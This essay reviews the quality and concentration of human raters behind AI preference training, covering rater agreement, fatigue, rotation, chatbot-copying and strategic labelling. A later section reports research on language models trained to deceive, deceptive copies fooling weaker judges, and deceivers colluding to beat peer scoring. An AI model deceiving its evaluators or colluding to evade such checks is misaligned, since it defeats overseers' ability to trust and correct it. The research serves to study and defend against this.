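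Raters can disagree even when they are careful. In OpenAI's *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), the researchers agreed with one another on about 65% of the hardest comparisons of summaries and 80% of the easiest. When they discussed the comparisons, they agreed on about 95%.

In the same project, one hired rater agreed with the researchers 72% of the time, and the most common verdict of three raters agreed with them 77% of the time. If each rater had been right 72% of the time and their mistakes had been independent, a majority of three would have been right 81% of the time. The shortfall may come from mistakes the raters shared, or from the researchers' own mistakes, which limit how often even a perfect panel could agree with them.

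Labelling projects often mix gold questions, whose answers the developer already knows, into the ordinary work. Judging one person takes quite a few of them. Suppose raters must get at least 70% right. With 20 gold questions, 9% of raters who are normally right 80% of the time would fail, and 25% of those who are normally right only 60% of the time would pass. With 50, those figures drop to 3% and 10%.

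The developer also has to be sure of the answers to gold questions, which rules out most close comparisons. An annotator could pass every test and still favour the longer answer whenever the choice was difficult.

Anthropic tried a looser approach, described in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). Its researchers guessed that people who wrote well would also judge well, so they checked samples of the raters' writing instead of their labels. The researchers later found that raters agreed with them only about 63% of the time. Raters often preferred answers with broken web links, which they could have detected by clicking on them.

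Anthropic's raters also did very unequal amounts of work. When the company chose which raters to keep, roughly 20 of them had supplied about 80% of the data. Most of the data came from Mechanical Turk, where the company paid raters per task. Those raters worked much faster than the ones on Upwork, where the company could easily pay by the hour. Paying per task may therefore have helped a few fast workers supply most of the data.

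An early precaution for limiting a biased group's influence appears in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), which used labels from Scale AI. The paper warns against judging a finished model with the same people who trained it, because the model may have learned to exploit their habits, and they would then approve of the result. Testing with a separate group can reveal a habit peculiar to the first, but it won't remove one that both groups share.

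### What companies disclose now

Companies have become less open about their raters since those papers came out. In *Decoding Alignment*, Chalkidis (2025) surveyed the public documents on six model families from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Alibaba, up to the release of GPT-5 in August 2025. The documents mostly described the form of labelling, such as choosing between two answers, and gave much less detail on how companies selected and trained the raters or how the raters' backgrounds might have affected the labels. He also criticised recent documents for not disclosing how the companies collected human feedback.

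Public reporting on this work still had gaps in September 2026, when Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk reviewed it. It describes outside vendors that concentrate workers in particular regions and labelling platforms with tens of thousands of workers, but it rarely shows which people do which tasks or what they have already seen that day. Outsiders therefore can't tell how concentrated the ratings behind today's leading models are. A vendor's supervisor could shift hundreds of people's labels at once by telling a team to prefer shorter answers, with no change in the published headcount.

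### OpenAssistant's volunteers

The best public record of an alternative comes from OpenAssistant, an open-source project that needed chatbot training data and had no money to pay for it. Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues (2023) report in *OpenAssistant Conversations* that more than 13,500 volunteers took part, writing both the user's and the assistant's messages and judging one another's contributions. The project collected 161,443 messages and 461,292 quality ratings.

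Volunteers earned points for completing tasks, but many of the points for a message depended on how others responded to it. A reply earned more if other volunteers ranked it highly, and its writer could lose points if they called it spam. The site also had a "Trollboard", a list of the users with the most reports, negative labels and down-votes. Moderators used it to decide whose work to inspect, and could delete everything a user had written.

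OpenAssistant's system resembles Slashdot's meta-moderation in that ordinary users checked one another and a small staff concentrated on the worst cases. But OpenAssistant's volunteers mostly judged messages rather than ratings, as Slashdot's meta-moderators did, so a volunteer who wrote good replies could have done well even if they ranked other people's replies carelessly.

The project's leaderboard counted each user's total rankings and "good" rankings separately, according to documentation from LAION, the research group that hosted the site. The documentation doesn't define "good". If a good ranking was one that matched other people's, the leaderboard would have rewarded conformity, as Community Notes does when it compares raters' ratings with the outcome.

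Kilcher and colleagues found the Trollboard effective. Their figures show that an automated filter rated the deleted messages as more toxic on average than the ones that stayed. This suggests moderators removed the right messages, but it provides little evidence about whether raters became more careful.

OpenAssistant also didn't cap how many ratings one person could give. A user could hold at most eight unfinished tasks from the previous five minutes, but this limit only kept people from reserving work. A small number of "power users" supplied a large share of the data. Kilcher and colleagues warn that these users' values and interests are probably overrepresented, and leave the size of the effect to future research.

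### What a cap would change

The effective number of raters is one measure of how concentrated the ratings are. It is one divided by the sum of the squares of each rater's share of the labels. If every rater supplies the same number of labels, it equals the actual number of raters.

Suppose a company has 40 raters, about as many as OpenAI hired for InstructGPT, and five of them supply half the labels. Each of the five has a share of 10%, and each of the other 35 has a share of about 1.43%. The effective number is

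1 / (5 × 0.1² + 35 × 0.0143²) = 17.5.

So the company has the equivalent of 17.5 equally active raters. Now suppose that most raters pick the longer of two equally good answers half the time, but those five pick it 70% of the time. This raises the average across all labels by 10 percentage points. If everyone supplied the same number of labels, the average would rise by only 2.5 points.

| Largest share one rater may supply | Share from the busiest five | Effective number of raters | Shift if those five lean 20 points | Shift if all 40 lean 20 points |
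|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cap | 50% | 17.5 | 10 points | 20 points |
| 5% | 25% | 35 | 5 points | 20 points |
| 2.5% | 12.5% | 40 | 2.5 points | 20 points |

If all 40 annotators share a bias, capping how much each one labels won't correct it, and neither will rotation if their replacements share it too. OpenAssistant may have had the same problem, since 89.1% of the volunteers who answered its survey were men and their median age was 26. Limiting the most active volunteers would have shifted more of the work to similar people.

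Real projects can be more concentrated than the example. If 20 people supplied 80% of Anthropic's data, its effective number of raters was at most 31, however many others took part. *A Glimpse Far into the Future* (Hata, Krishna and colleagues, 2016) reports on a project in which 2,674 people described images. Each of the busiest 1% did nearly 1% of the work, and the busiest 20% together did 92%, so the effective number can't have been much above 320.

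If the company needed 10,000 labels, a cap would cut the busiest five raters in the example from 1,000 labels each to 250, and the other 35 would have to do 75% more. The company could instead keep all the labels and give less weight to those from busy raters, but it would be paying for labels it barely used.

The busiest raters may also be the best. If the five busiest were right 80% of the time and the rest 65%, giving every rater an equal share of the work would lower the average accuracy of a label from 72.5% to 66.9%. A company that had carefully checked its busiest raters might reasonably prefer to keep giving them more of the work.

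The effective number also doesn't measure whether people make the same mistakes. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk give an example of 1,000 raters in teams of 200, where shared conditions produce a correlation of 0.1 between teammates' judgments. By the formula that Kohli applied to AI judges, each team is equivalent to 200 / (1 + 199 × 0.1), or 9.6 independent raters, so the five teams together are equivalent to only 48. Nobody has measured the actual correlation in this kind of work. But if it arises because teammates share a supervisor and a schedule, smaller teams would help much more than capping individuals. With the same correlation, 50 teams of 20 would be equivalent to about 345 independent raters.

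### Months of the same work

The case for rotating raters depends partly on whether their work gets worse when they do it for a long time. The largest study found that it mostly doesn't. Hata and colleagues analysed nine million labels from Mechanical Turk workers who described images, wrote questions about them, or checked other people's answers. The busiest image describers worked the equivalent of 45 eight-hour days.

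Among people who completed at least 100 tasks, the accuracy of image descriptions fell from 97.9% at the start to 96.6% at the end. For written questions and answers, accuracy fell from 88.4% to 87.5%, and the checkers' agreement with the majority rose from 88.1% to 89.0%. A person's first five tasks predicted their accuracy in the last tenth of their work with an average error of 3.4 percentage points.

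Unlike employees who have to finish a shift, these people could stop whenever they felt tired, and some of those who found the work exhausting probably left before reaching 100 tasks. The study also measured change over a person's whole time on a task, so it could have missed a dip late each evening. Its tasks, such as saying whether a dog is catching a frisbee, were also easier than judging two long answers about tax law.

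Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, found a much bigger change. Three students labelled 3,565 tweets in Setswana, a language of southern Africa, as positive, negative, neutral, mixed or unclear. The students' agreement score, which is 0 when raters agree no more often than random labels would and 100 when they always agree, fell from 92 in the first batch to 60 in the seventh. That means two students gave the same label to roughly 94% of tweets at first and about 70% by the end.

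Two of the three students also began to give the same label more times in a row, which Abdulmumin and colleagues interpret as working on autopilot. Their average run grew from about 1.4 or 1.5 labels to between 1.7 and 1.9. That change is modest, since the same mix of labels in random order would give an average run of about 1.6. The tweets didn't seem to get harder in the ways the researchers could measure, but the fifth batch coincided with assignment deadlines and tests, and the seventh overlapped with exam preparation.

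Timing predicted agreement best. The three students' agreement score was 98 when they all labelled a tweet within a minute of one another, and 65 when they did so more than a day apart. Abdulmumin and colleagues think that people working at the same time have similar energy levels and read borderline cases in a similar way. But the students labelled the same tweet within the same minute 901 times, so they may have been sitting together, and they could have talked about the tweets even though the software hid their labels from one another. OpenAI's researchers reached 95% agreement only when they discussed their comparisons.

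If the students did confer early on, some of the fall in agreement came from their starting to work separately, not from fatigue. The later labels might then be better evidence, because the three students made them independently.

Speed is an unreliable warning sign. The students got faster, from about 20 seconds a tweet to under nine, but most of that happened before agreement fell. In *Integrating Crowdsourcing and Active Learning for Classification of Work-Life Events from Tweets* (2020), labels that took less than 90 seconds were significantly worse, while taking longer than that brought no further improvement. But clicking through that task without reading took 57 seconds on average, so the 90-second cutoff may mainly have caught people who weren't reading.

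None of these studies assigned some raters to take breaks or switch to different work while others continued as usual. They can therefore show whether quality changed over time, but not whether rest would have prevented the change.

### Distressing material

Content moderators have reported exposure to violent material, heavy workloads and little support, and some people who rate chatbot answers work for the same kinds of vendors. But no direct evidence yet supports Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk's hypothesis that strain pushes raters toward comforting answers.

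Their calculation shows why a small effect could matter. If raters make 20% of the labels under strain, and strain makes them 15 percentage points more likely to choose the comforting answer, then a pair of answers that should split raters 50–50 splits them 53–47. The reward model then scores the comforting answer about 0.12 points higher than the other.

Training multiplies the odds of the comforting answer by e^(0.12/λ), where λ is the strength of the penalty for drifting from the original chatbot. If λ is 0.1, the odds rise by a factor of 3.3, so a chatbot that would otherwise give the two answers equally often would give the comforting one about 77% of the time. This calculation assumes ideal training, and real training might amplify the bias less.

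The strain could come from distressing conversations in the preference work itself or from other work, such as labelling violent content. Moving people from safety labelling to preference ranking would give them a rest, but the effects of the first job could carry over into their labels in the second. If the effect on a person grew in proportion to what they had seen, sharing the distressing work among twice as many people would halve the effect on each but leave the overall average unchanged. Rotation would therefore reduce the bias only if long exposure did disproportionate harm or if people recovered between turns.

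Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose an audit in which outsiders would compare how public models answer distressed and neutral messages. If raters' strain causes the extra comfort, it should appear mainly in replies to distressed people. But a company might have designed its chatbot to comfort distressed people more, so the audit couldn't establish the cause. A more direct test would check whether raters' preferences shift as they see more distressing content, but this requires records that only companies and vendors have.

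A company could randomly choose which raters see distressing conversations, then give all raters the same ordinary comparisons and check whether the two groups' ratings differ.

### Raters who contradict themselves

Some raters disagree with their own earlier judgments even when nothing suggests they were tired. Ghafouri and colleagues studied two sets of ratings on 100-point scales, one of chatbot answers and one of how harmful prompts were. They counted a contradiction when someone scored a pair of very similar items at least 15 points apart. The typical rater contradicted themselves on 56% of such pairs in the first set and 37% in the second. One person scored the same chatbot greeting 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another scored two requests for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor's safety systems 100 and 0.

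The less consistent half of the raters was also more lenient, scoring prompts as about 13 points less harmful than the more consistent half did. This difference matters most for small panels. If a developer draws five people at random from a large pool, all five will come from the same half about one time in 16, and the panel's average could then depend heavily on which half it was. In a simulation with panels of five, using only the more consistent raters changed the majority verdict on 17 prompts, and using only the less consistent ones changed it on 11.

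The consistent raters may not have been right. For this comparison, Ghafouri and colleagues measured how much each person's scores varied among prompts on the same theme, relative to how much they varied overall. By this measure, someone who called every prompt about privacy equally harmful would look more consistent than someone who noticed real differences between those prompts. The researchers also leave open whether filtering or weighting raters by consistency would produce a better reward model.

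They found no way to identify inconsistent raters in advance, because age, politics, education and personality explained almost none of the inconsistency. But checking people as they work is cheap. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5–8% of each rater's items, with at least 20 other items in between. For 10,000 ratings at 50 cents each, repeating 5% adds $250 to the $5,000 cost. If the company also recorded when people took breaks, the repeated items could show whether raters contradicted themselves more at the end of a shift. Gold questions can't do this for matters of taste, because they need a correct answer.

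### The price of rotation

No published trial appears to have tested capping or rotating the right to rate preference data. In the closest experiment, Hata and colleagues randomly assigned 1,134 workers different standards for accepting their work. Workers didn't adjust their effort to the standard, and those who fell short tended to leave. This finding can help in setting a pass mark, but it doesn't show what happens when good raters have to stop.

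The most obvious cost of making raters leave is training their replacements. If a new rater needs ten hours of training and then works for 100 hours, training takes up 9% of the paid time. If the rater has to leave after 20 hours of work, it takes up a third.

The company also loses people just as they become good at the job. *Much Ado About Time* (2016), a study of people labelling videos, found that quality rose as workers became familiar with the tasks. Anthropic's researchers likewise thought that the quality of their raters had probably improved during the project. Hata and colleagues found that, for images, five tasks were enough to predict how well someone would work for months. If that holds here, a company has good reason to find the best people early and keep them.

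Standards can also drift, because each new group has to work out for itself what "helpful" means. Its labels may then differ from the previous group's even if the answers are equally good. Anthropic had a similar problem when it tested whether fresh feedback every week improved its models. The mix of raters changed over the same period, which made the improvement harder to interpret. Having the outgoing and incoming raters judge some of the same items would show how much their standards differ, but it would mean paying for those labels twice.

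Raters' work can also drift when the same people stay on. Anthropic discouraged its raters from repeating themselves, and suspected that those who had done the task many times were having increasingly unusual conversations with the models. A company could compromise by replacing a few raters at a time, so that experienced raters are always there to train new ones. But the experienced raters would also pass on their habits, as audit partners may do when their successors shadow them.

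### Forty raters and one chatbot

Caps and rotation count people, which makes sense only if the people do their own judging. A rater who has three minutes to compare two long answers can paste both into a chatbot and ask which is better. If 12 of the 40 raters in the earlier example simply copied the same chatbot's verdicts, they would act as one rater with 30% of the labels. The effective number of raters would fall from 40 to

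1 / (0.3² + 28 × 0.025²) = 9.3.

If 20 of 40 annotators with equal workloads took their labels from the same chatbot, the effective number of independent annotators would be 3.8. A cap on each person's share of the labels would not prevent this, because each account would still supply only 2.5% of them. Using different chatbots might not help much, since Kohli found that nine language models were worth about two independent votes.

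A rater who uses a chatbot to look up a medication dose and then decides which answer explains it better is still contributing a judgment, unlike one who copies the chatbot's choice. Using chatbots may well make the labels more accurate, because the best models now know more than most raters about most subjects. But a company that pays for human labels partly to check its AI judges gains little if the raters are passing on the opinion of a similar AI.

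OpenAssistant tried to keep chatbot-written replies out of its data. LAION's *Classifying an assistant reply* told reviewers to mark down such replies and suggested using detection software. The project also banned users who posted them and searched for telltale phrases such as "as a large language model". These methods work only on text, whereas a preference label is usually a single click that looks the same whether the rater read both answers or asked a chatbot.

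A developer could instead plant comparisons that popular chatbots are known to get wrong and look for raters who make the same mistakes. The developer would have to replace these comparisons with each new generation of models, and suitable ones would become harder to find as chatbots improved. Some honest raters would also get them wrong, because people may be misled by the same answers as chatbots.

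## Peer scoring applied to AI feedback

When one AI model judges another, a capable model can fool a judge that knows less than it does. In *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026) tried replacing the judge's verdict with peer prediction. Their weak model, which they call the expert, only predicts what another model will answer, instead of judging whether an answer is good.

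### Predicting one answer from another

Several models, the participants, answer the same question. The expert estimates the probability of one participant's answer twice, first without seeing anyone else's answer and then after reading another participant's. The participant whose answer the expert read scores

log P(peer's answer, given own answer) − log P(peer's answer).

Every participant takes this role with every other, and its final score is the average.

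Suppose a question has two equally common answers, and honest participants agree 80% of the time. The expert initially gives a peer a 50% chance of choosing each answer. After reading an honest participant's answer, it raises the chance that the peer gives the same answer to 80%. The participant scores log(0.8/0.5) = 0.47 if the peer agrees and log(0.2/0.5) = −0.92 if not, which averages 0.19. A participant that always reports the opposite of what it believes averages −0.64, as long as the expert takes its answers at face value. If all participants give the same answer to every question, the strategy that paid best in the Halloween experiment, they all score zero because the expert can predict that answer without their help.

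The score should also favour participants that know more. In their conference slides, Qiu and colleagues ask how many times a circle of radius 1 turns as it rolls once around a circle of radius 3, and then what other people in the room would say. The right answer is four, but three is tempting. Someone who knows the answer is four can often guess that others will say three, while someone who says three has little reason to expect others to say four.

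### Shared beliefs or a very large pool

Qiu and colleagues prove two theorems about when honesty is the best strategy. One assumes that participants and experts have the same beliefs about how likely each combination of answers is. Honesty is then an equilibrium, and no other equilibrium gives anyone a higher average score. This is because the average honest score measures how much one answer reveals about another, and distorting an answer can't make it reveal more. But it can reveal just as much. If every participant swapped "yes" and "no" and the expert knew it, the scores would be the same. The proof also doesn't cover participants that answer from some other shared cue, as students could if they all graded on length.

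The other theorem allows beliefs to differ, provided that participants and experts are random draws from the same population and their beliefs don't differ too wildly. Let I limit how much one answer can change the log probability of another, and let L limit how far two beliefs about the same answer can differ, also in logs. If there are A possible answers, then with probability 1 − δ nobody can gain more than ε by lying, as long as the numbers of participants and experts are each at least

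(16(I + L)/ε) × log((I + L)/ε + A/δ).

With I and L both equal to 1, four possible answers, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, this comes to about 1,470 participants and as many experts. For written answers of up to about 1,000 characters, it is about 1.6 million of each. Smaller pools may work, since the formula gives a sufficient number but not a necessary one. But the main experiments used a handful of participants and usually one expert, so the theorem doesn't explain their results.

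### Repairing a model trained to deceive

The experiments used 37,079 questions from 85 domains, including maths, medicine and law. The researchers had the correct answers but used them only to measure accuracy.

The researchers first trained a Llama model with 8 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) on 50,000 deceptive answers, which made it much less accurate. To repair it, they had four copies of the original model answer questions and instructed one of them to deceive. An expert model with only 135 million parameters scored the answers. The researchers then trained the damaged model on 120,000 pairs, each with a high-scoring and a low-scoring answer, and it regained most of its lost accuracy. Training on an ordinary judge's verdicts worked less well, even when the judge had 7 billion parameters.

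This is an impressive result for such a small expert. The method needed no answer key, but it relied on honest answers outnumbering deceptive ones, and three of the four copies were honest. The researchers also prepared the pairs in advance, so the damaged model could not try new answers and find which ones earned undeserved high scores. Qiu and colleagues conclude that the method withstands pressure from training, but a model that could keep trying new answers would be a much harder test.

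### Small experts and large deceivers

In another set of experiments, honest and deceptive copies of the same model answered questions, and the researchers tested how well peer scores distinguished the two. Ordinary judges did worse than random guessing against deceivers 5 to 20 times their size. Peer scores still worked when the participants were more than 100 times the size of the expert, and generally worked better as the gap grew.

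Qiu and colleagues explain this by comparing the expert to a juror. A capable juror can work out most of the case alone, but a less capable one depends more on the witness, so honest testimony helps that juror more and false testimony does more damage. The pattern also held with participants from different model families, and with a model that Wen and colleagues had made misleading through ordinary RLHF.

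But a more capable expert can make the scores worse. The researchers also measured the correlation between scores and whether individual answers were correct:

| Parameters of the expert or judge | Peer score | Ordinary judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0.135 billion | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 0.5 billion | 0.19 | −0.02 |
| 1 billion | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| 3 billion | −0.04 | 0.19 |
| 7 billion | −0.16 | 0.24 |

With the largest expert, wrong answers tended to score higher than right ones. The largest ordinary judge did better than any of the peer scores, so a company with a capable judge it trusts has little reason to switch to peer scoring.

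Size isn't a reliable guide to choosing an expert either. In a test that paired various experts with honest and deceptive versions of various models, the honest version scored higher on 44% to 81% of questions, depending on the pairing. One of the best results came from an expert several times larger than the participants. Qiu and colleagues recommend trying several experts on a small set of questions with known answers, which requires some of the trusted checking that peer prediction was meant to avoid.

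The correlation between average peer scores and accuracy also varied by subject, from 0.80 in maths to 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. *Let's Measure Information Step-by-Step* (2025) also found that similar scores are informative but far from decisive, ranking a pair of faithful answers above a pair containing a problematic one 64% to 77% of the time.

### When half the pool lies

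The theorems show only that one participant can't gain by lying while the rest are honest. In an appendix, Qiu and colleagues tried one, two and three deceivers among four copies of the 8-billion-parameter model. With a 7-billion-parameter expert, a lone deceiver scored worse than the honest copies, but deceivers outscored them once they made up half the pool. With a 0.36-billion-parameter expert, honest copies still did better against two deceivers, and results were mixed against three. With this smaller expert, if a single copy switched from honesty to deception, its score generally fell, however many others were already lying.

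Even this was a mild test of collusion, because the deceivers had similar instructions but no way to agree on which false answers to give. Suppose two participants in the earlier two-answer example share a secret list of random answers, and the expert has learned from past questions that they always match. Each scores log(1/0.5) = 0.69 for predicting the other and nothing for predicting honest participants. Honest participants score 0.19 for each honest peer, so in a pool of six, with three honest peers each, they total 0.58. The pool would need at least seven participants before the honest ones outscored the colluding pair.

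Models might also learn to collude without being told to. Chen, Zhu and Han (2025), in *Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games*, prove that models that repeatedly adjust to peer scores can settle on truthful reports, but this depends on the reward. *PROVE* (2026) studies agents that can accept a peer's work without evidence. Accepting gains 1 point if the work is correct and loses 1 + λ points if it isn't, while rejecting loses 1 point if the work is correct and gains 1 if it isn't. If λ is 0, accepting everything scores better than rejecting everything whenever peers are right more than half the time. The more accurate the peers are, the larger λ must be to reverse this. If they are right 90% of the time, λ has to exceed 16.

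### From models to people

Most of these experiments show that peer scores can separate honest answers from deceptive ones, but not that the scores make anyone honest. The researchers told participants to be honest or deceptive. Unlike the people in the Halloween experiment, these participants weren't trying to earn a high score.

*Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026) shows that scoring AI agents' reports about one another could in theory produce any behaviour the designer wants, partly because rewards for AI can be unlimited and need not cost money. But a company has to pay its human raters wages, and they may dislike pay that depends on somebody else's answer.

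Human raters also give an expert much less to work with. In Qiu and colleagues' experiments, the expert read a participant's full reasoning, but a preference label is usually one click. *Carrot and Stick* (2024) proposes paying each rater for such labels based on the labels of two other raters. Suppose Ann says that answer A is better than answer B. If she means it, she should think a third answer, C, has a better chance of beating B than of beating A. She earns a bonus if Ben prefers C to B, and pays an equal penalty if Carla prefers C to A. If Ann puts those chances at 70% and 55%, her expected gain from an honest report is 0.15 of the bonus, and her expected loss from the opposite report is the same amount.

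The payment assumes that preferences are consistent across raters, so that if most people prefer A to B and B to C, at least as many prefer A to C. Choosing by length meets this condition perfectly, and if everyone picked the longer answer, each rater would average 0.33, more than twice what Ann expects for her honest opinion. *Information Elicitation by Ordinal Agreement* (2026) extends peer payments from single comparisons to whole rankings, but tests them only on artificial data and an existing set of people's sushi preferences.

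Peer scores may be more useful for detecting raters who copy from chatbots. In *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025) compare raters' answers after accounting for what a chatbot would have said, so two raters who copied the same chatbot get no credit for agreeing. The method detected low-effort cheating in real crowdsourcing data, but the developer needs labels from chatbots similar to those the raters use.

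### Giving accurate raters more weight

Hao and Duan (2026), in *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing*, don't compare raters with one another at all. Each rater gives the probability that one answer is right, such as a claim that a road is congested. Traffic sensors or a similar source later reveal the truth, and the system multiplies the rater's weight by

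1 − α × (average squared error),

where α is a small number that sets how fast weights fall. Everyone starts with a weight of 1. If α is 0.1, a rater with an average squared error of 0.04 still has a weight of 0.67 after 100 rounds, while one with an error of 0.25 is down to 0.08.

Raters who want the most influence do best by being honest. Someone who thinks a road has a 60% chance of being congested expects a squared error of 0.24 for saying 60%, and 0.40 for saying 100%. Hao and Duan also prove that, with N raters and T rounds, the system's average squared error exceeds the best rater's by at most 3√(ln N / 2T). For 40 raters and 1,000 rounds, this bound is 0.13, which is still large, since answering 50% every time gives an error of 0.25.

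The researchers tested the method on simulated workers and then on GPT-2, a small, old language model, with radio receivers in place of human raters. The receivers reported whether a channel was busy. GPT-2 learned more from their weighted reports than from reports combined by the other methods, though the advantage shrank slightly as the number of receivers grew.

The method gains accuracy by concentrating power. In one simulation with five workers, the best ended up with over 90% of the weight, making the effective number of raters about 1.2. That might be sensible for traffic reports, but in AI feedback the model directly absorbs any bias the favoured rater has. The method also can't determine which of two tactful replies is kinder, because there is no later sensor reading to check the ratings against.

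### Testing users with a weaker model

ChatGPT sometimes shows users two answers and asks which they prefer. These users know what they wanted to find out, but some click without reading. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, propose taking the two answers from models of different quality. If attentive users prefer the stronger model's answer with probability μ, a user with attentiveness η, between 0 and 1, should choose it with probability

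1/2 + η(μ − 1/2).

When μ is 0.74, a fully attentive user picks the stronger model 74% of the time, and someone clicking at random picks it half the time. If the company kept users who chose it at least 31 times out of 50, it would keep about 6% of the random clickers and lose about 2% of the attentive users. Cai and Li estimate attentiveness with a statistical model instead of a fixed cutoff, then discard the labels of the least attentive users. They prove that the estimates of how attentiveness varies among users approach the truth as the numbers of users and labels grow, provided μ is known and the same for everyone. The method helps identify careless users but gives them no reason to take more care.

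Cai and Li had no real users to test this on, so they simulated 400, with 50 labels each, using a reward model to generate the attentive users' labels. They trained one model on all the labels and another on labels from the top 80% of users. In four comparisons, filtering raised the trained model's win rate against the original model by one to six percentage points, for example from 63% to 67%.

Filtering can also go too far and leave too little data. A similar tradeoff applies to the gap in quality between the two models. When the models were equally good, filtering didn't help, because attentive and careless users looked alike. When the gap was very large, careless users were easy to spot, but the weaker model's poor answers made less useful training examples.

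Like Arena's checks for unusual voters, the filter may remove honest people. A user who prefers the weaker model's short, plain answers looks the same as someone clicking at random. A user who always picks the longer answer may look attentive if the stronger model writes more. This problem couldn't appear in the simulation because all its attentive users had the same taste.

### Exaggerated preferences

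Attentive raters may still lie to make the final model suit them better. Suppose Ann cares only about accuracy, Ben cares only about warmth, and Carla cares about both. A developer has to choose between two styles of answer:

| | Accuracy | Warmth |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced style | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Blunt style | 0.75 | 0 |

| | Weight on accuracy | Weight on warmth |
|---|---|---|
| Ann | 1 | 0 |
| Ben | 0 | 1 |
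| Carla | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Average | 0.53 | 0.53 |

With the average weights, the balanced style scores 0.53 and the blunt style 0.40. But if Ann labels answers as though she hated warmth, with a weight of −1, the average weight on warmth drops to 0.2. The balanced style then scores 0.37, so the blunt style wins, as Ann wanted. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, which gives a two-person version of this example, proves that in the worst case one such rater can make the trained model almost arbitrarily bad.

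A method is strategyproof if no rater can gain by lying. The same paper proves that, in the worst case, a strategyproof method with k raters achieves at most 1/k of the total satisfaction that the best model would provide, or 2.5% with 40 raters. This follows from a classic result in voting theory, which implies that such a method must either let one fixed rater decide or restrict the choice to two fixed options.

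The paper's solution is to use medians and tolerate a small incentive to lie. The developer estimates each rater's weights from their labels and takes the median for each feature. In the example, the median weight on warmth is 0.6 whether Ann reports 0 or −1, so her lie doesn't affect it. Because the estimates are uncertain, the method also chooses the model that does best under the least favourable weights consistent with the data.

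The guarantee requires that the chatbot can vary each feature independently, so that making it warmer never has to make it less accurate. If d is the number of features and n is the number of labels per rater, the most a rater can gain by lying shrinks in proportion to √(d/n). The trained model falls short of the best one by at most an amount that grows in proportion to

√(d/k) + k√(d/n).

More raters reduce the first term but increase the second. If the number of raters doubles, each rater has to supply four times as many labels to keep the second term from growing, so the total number of labels rises eightfold. Rationing makes this harder because a cap on each person's labels keeps n small, which makes it difficult to estimate what each rater wants. These are worst-case limits and the paper's main results are purely theoretical, so it is unknown how much quality a real chatbot would lose.

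Ann's lie works because the developer infers from her labels how strongly she feels, so recording less might reduce the problem. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) proves that if raters can misreport only which option they prefer, and not how strongly, ordinary RLHF approaches a strategyproof rule that in effect holds a separate vote on each issue. Ann would then gain nothing by exaggerating, but a rater with a slight preference would count as much as one with a strong preference.
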